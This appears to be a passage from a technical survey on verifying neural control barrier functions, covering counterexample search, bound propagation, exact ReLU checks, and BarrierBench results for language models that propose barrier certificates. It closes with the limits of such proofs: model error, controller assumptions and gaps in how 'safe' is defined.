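A single state that violates the condition proves that a barrier is invalid, so it makes sense to look for one before attempting a proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It starts from many states at once and uses gradient descent to reduce the margin by which the condition holds. After each step, it moves any state that has left the region under test back inside. This search can find small regions of violation that random sampling would miss, but a violation may still exist even if it finds none.

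When a counterexample turns up, the usual response is to repair the network:

1. Add the counterexample, and often states near it, to the training data.
2. Retrain the network.
3. Search again over the whole region.
4. Attempt a proof once the search finds nothing.

The third step has to cover the whole region because retraining changes the network everywhere and can create a violation where the network passed before. The loop may never end. For example, if the labels mark as safe a state from which a crash is unavoidable, retraining cannot satisfy both the label and the rate condition.

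### Proving the condition with bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region at once. Suppose we want to prove that

F(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x

is positive for all x from −1 to 1. Its true minimum is 0.3, at x = 0. The simplest method bounds each part separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.2, which proves nothing. The method is too pessimistic because ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is zero or negative, while −0.5x is −0.5 only when x is 1.

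Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by replacing each curved or bent function with straight lines above and below it. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x). With a slope of 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and F is at least 0.3, which proves the claim. With a slope of 0, the bound is still −0.2, but splitting the region at zero fixes this because ReLU is exactly linear on each half. Verifiers keep splitting until they prove every piece, find a piece that definitely contains a violation, or run out of time. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

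Checking a CBF requires bounds on the network's slope as well as its output, because the rate condition multiplies the slope of h by the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues extend bound propagation to the slope and use McCormick relaxation, a standard technique, to bound the products linearly. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split the longest edge of any piece that remains undecided. Most of the splitting occurs where h or the margin in the rate condition is close to zero.

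The verifier should prove that, at each state in the box, either h is negative or the rate condition holds. The condition need not hold where h is negative, and it often cannot, for example when a vehicle can no longer stop in time. Li and colleagues point out that a check requiring such conditions throughout a box is likely to fail even for a valid certificate.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, a general-purpose solver that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The benchmark systems had two to four state variables, and the computer had a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

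| Units per layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method proved all six networks valid. Networks with two layers of 64 units took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes to verify, so network size alone does not determine the difficulty.

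### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, on each of which h equals w·x + b for some constant vector w and number b, so an exact check is possible. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider systems whose controller is already fixed, so that each state x changes at a known rate f(x). They prove that the safe set is forward invariant exactly when the motion never points outward, meaning that w·f(x) is at least zero at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary crosses.

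Their algorithm takes one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a piece on the boundary. It then moves from piece to neighboring piece, which covers the whole boundary only if the boundary is connected. An earlier exact method also had to check every combination of pieces that meet at a point. If ten pieces meet, the earlier method checks 1,023 combinations, while the newer one checks at most ten pieces.

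Ren and colleagues tested 24 neural certificates for four systems. The times are presumably in seconds.

| State variables | Certificates | Largest network (hidden units) | Found invalid | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 192 | 2 | 4 to 774 |
| 3 | 6 | 192 | 1 | 5 to 19,686 |
| 4 | 7 | 48 | 2 | 8 to 22,571 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 348 to 31,113 |

Seven of the 24 were invalid, which is direct evidence that training alone does not produce reliable barriers. The earlier method verified only five and, for the rest, reached no conclusion or ran out of memory.

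Verification time rises steeply with the size of the system and the network. For the system with four variables, increasing a single hidden layer from 16 to 48 units raised the time from about 10 to 9,993. With six variables, a network with 24 hidden units took over eight hours, if the times are in seconds. A language model's hidden state typically has thousands of dimensions, so these methods are far from verifying a barrier like BarrierSteer's.

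Simplifying the barrier is sometimes easier than building a better verifier. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, call verifying complex barriers computationally prohibitive and instead cover an irregular safe region with several simple ones. The controller enforces one barrier at a time. It switches when the current barrier's range of allowed actions falls below one threshold and another barrier's range exceeds a higher one. The gap between the thresholds prevents endless switching. For polynomial systems, the proof can use sum-of-squares programming, which shows that an expression cannot be negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

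### BarrierBench: language models as designers of barriers

Instead of training a network, an engineer can ask a language model to propose a formula for the barrier and then check it with a solver. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model also has to design the controller.

One of their examples has four variables. The first changes at a rate of 4.5 − x₁ and the second at x₁ − x₂ − 3, while the other two shrink toward zero. The system starts near x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and must avoid a box where x₁ and x₂ are both between 9 and 10. In the sign convention used here, the model's certificate was

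h = 25 − (x₁ − 4.5)² − (x₂ − 1.5)² − x₃² − x₄².

The safe set is a ball of radius 5 around the point where the system comes to rest. It contains the starting states but not the forbidden box, and at every point on its surface the system moves inward.

Taheri and colleagues compared a single prompt with an iterative framework. The framework looks up a similar problem it has already solved and gives it to the model as an example. It tests the model's proposal on 5,000 sampled states, then uses a solver to attempt a proof. If either check fails, the model tries again, and after a failed proof it also receives the violated conditions and counterexamples. The model gets up to five rounds with four revisions each.

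| Model | Solved with one prompt | Solved with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41% | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17% | 46% |

Much of the gain comes from the extra attempts. With the framework, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 problems on its first try and another 41 after revisions or new rounds. With a single prompt, it solved 41. The unsolved problems had complicated dynamics, often with trigonometric and exponential terms, and in some cases the solver failed to reach a decision. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

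Some of the problems are also easy. In one, each step shrinks the state to a hundredth of its size. In another, four unlimited inputs act directly on four state variables, which avoids the difficulty of limited actuators. The approach is sound even when the model is unreliable, because the solver rejects wrong formulas.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers the equations given to the verifier, not the machine. In the example with weak brakes, a verifier would correctly prove that the barrier is valid for braking at 8 m/s², and the vehicle would still hit the wall. Wabersich and colleagues note that all the main types of safety filter rely on a model of the dynamics, and that deriving and verifying an accurate one is among the most time-consuming parts of the design. Learning the model does not remove the problem. Vertovec and colleagues' method can handle dynamics represented by a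 neural network, but the proof then covers only that network.

The remedy is to prove the condition for a range of models. If the brakes may be up to 10% weaker than specified, the barrier should use a deceleration of 7.2 m/s², which raises the required distance at 20 m/s from 25 to 27.8 meters. More generally, if the true motion can differ from the model by at most w and the slope of h never exceeds L, proving the rate condition with an extra margin of w·L covers the difference.

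Each proof also makes assumptions about the controller. Ren and colleagues check one fixed controller, so their result no longer applies once the policy is retrained. Vertovec and colleagues prove that every safe state has an action that satisfies the barrier condition, so their result covers any policy as long as a filter enforces that condition. Both proofs assume continuous time, so a digital controller, which holds each action until the next update, needs the extra margin described earlier.

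An error in the definition of "safe" is harder to detect. In the BarrierBench example, the point x₁ = 8, x₂ = 1.5, with the other variables at zero, is inside the certified ball. If that point were hazardous but missing from the unsafe set, the proof would still be correct and the filter would let the system go there. The same thing happens with a learned barrier for text when the people who label the responses overlook a type of harm.

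If h regularly falls faster in operation than the model predicts, either the system's dynamics have changed or the model was wrong from the start. This comparison cannot detect a hazard that was left out of the unsafe set, because h can behave exactly as predicted while the system approaches that hazard. Finding such omissions requires a separate review of the unsafe set, for instance against records of accidents and near misses.
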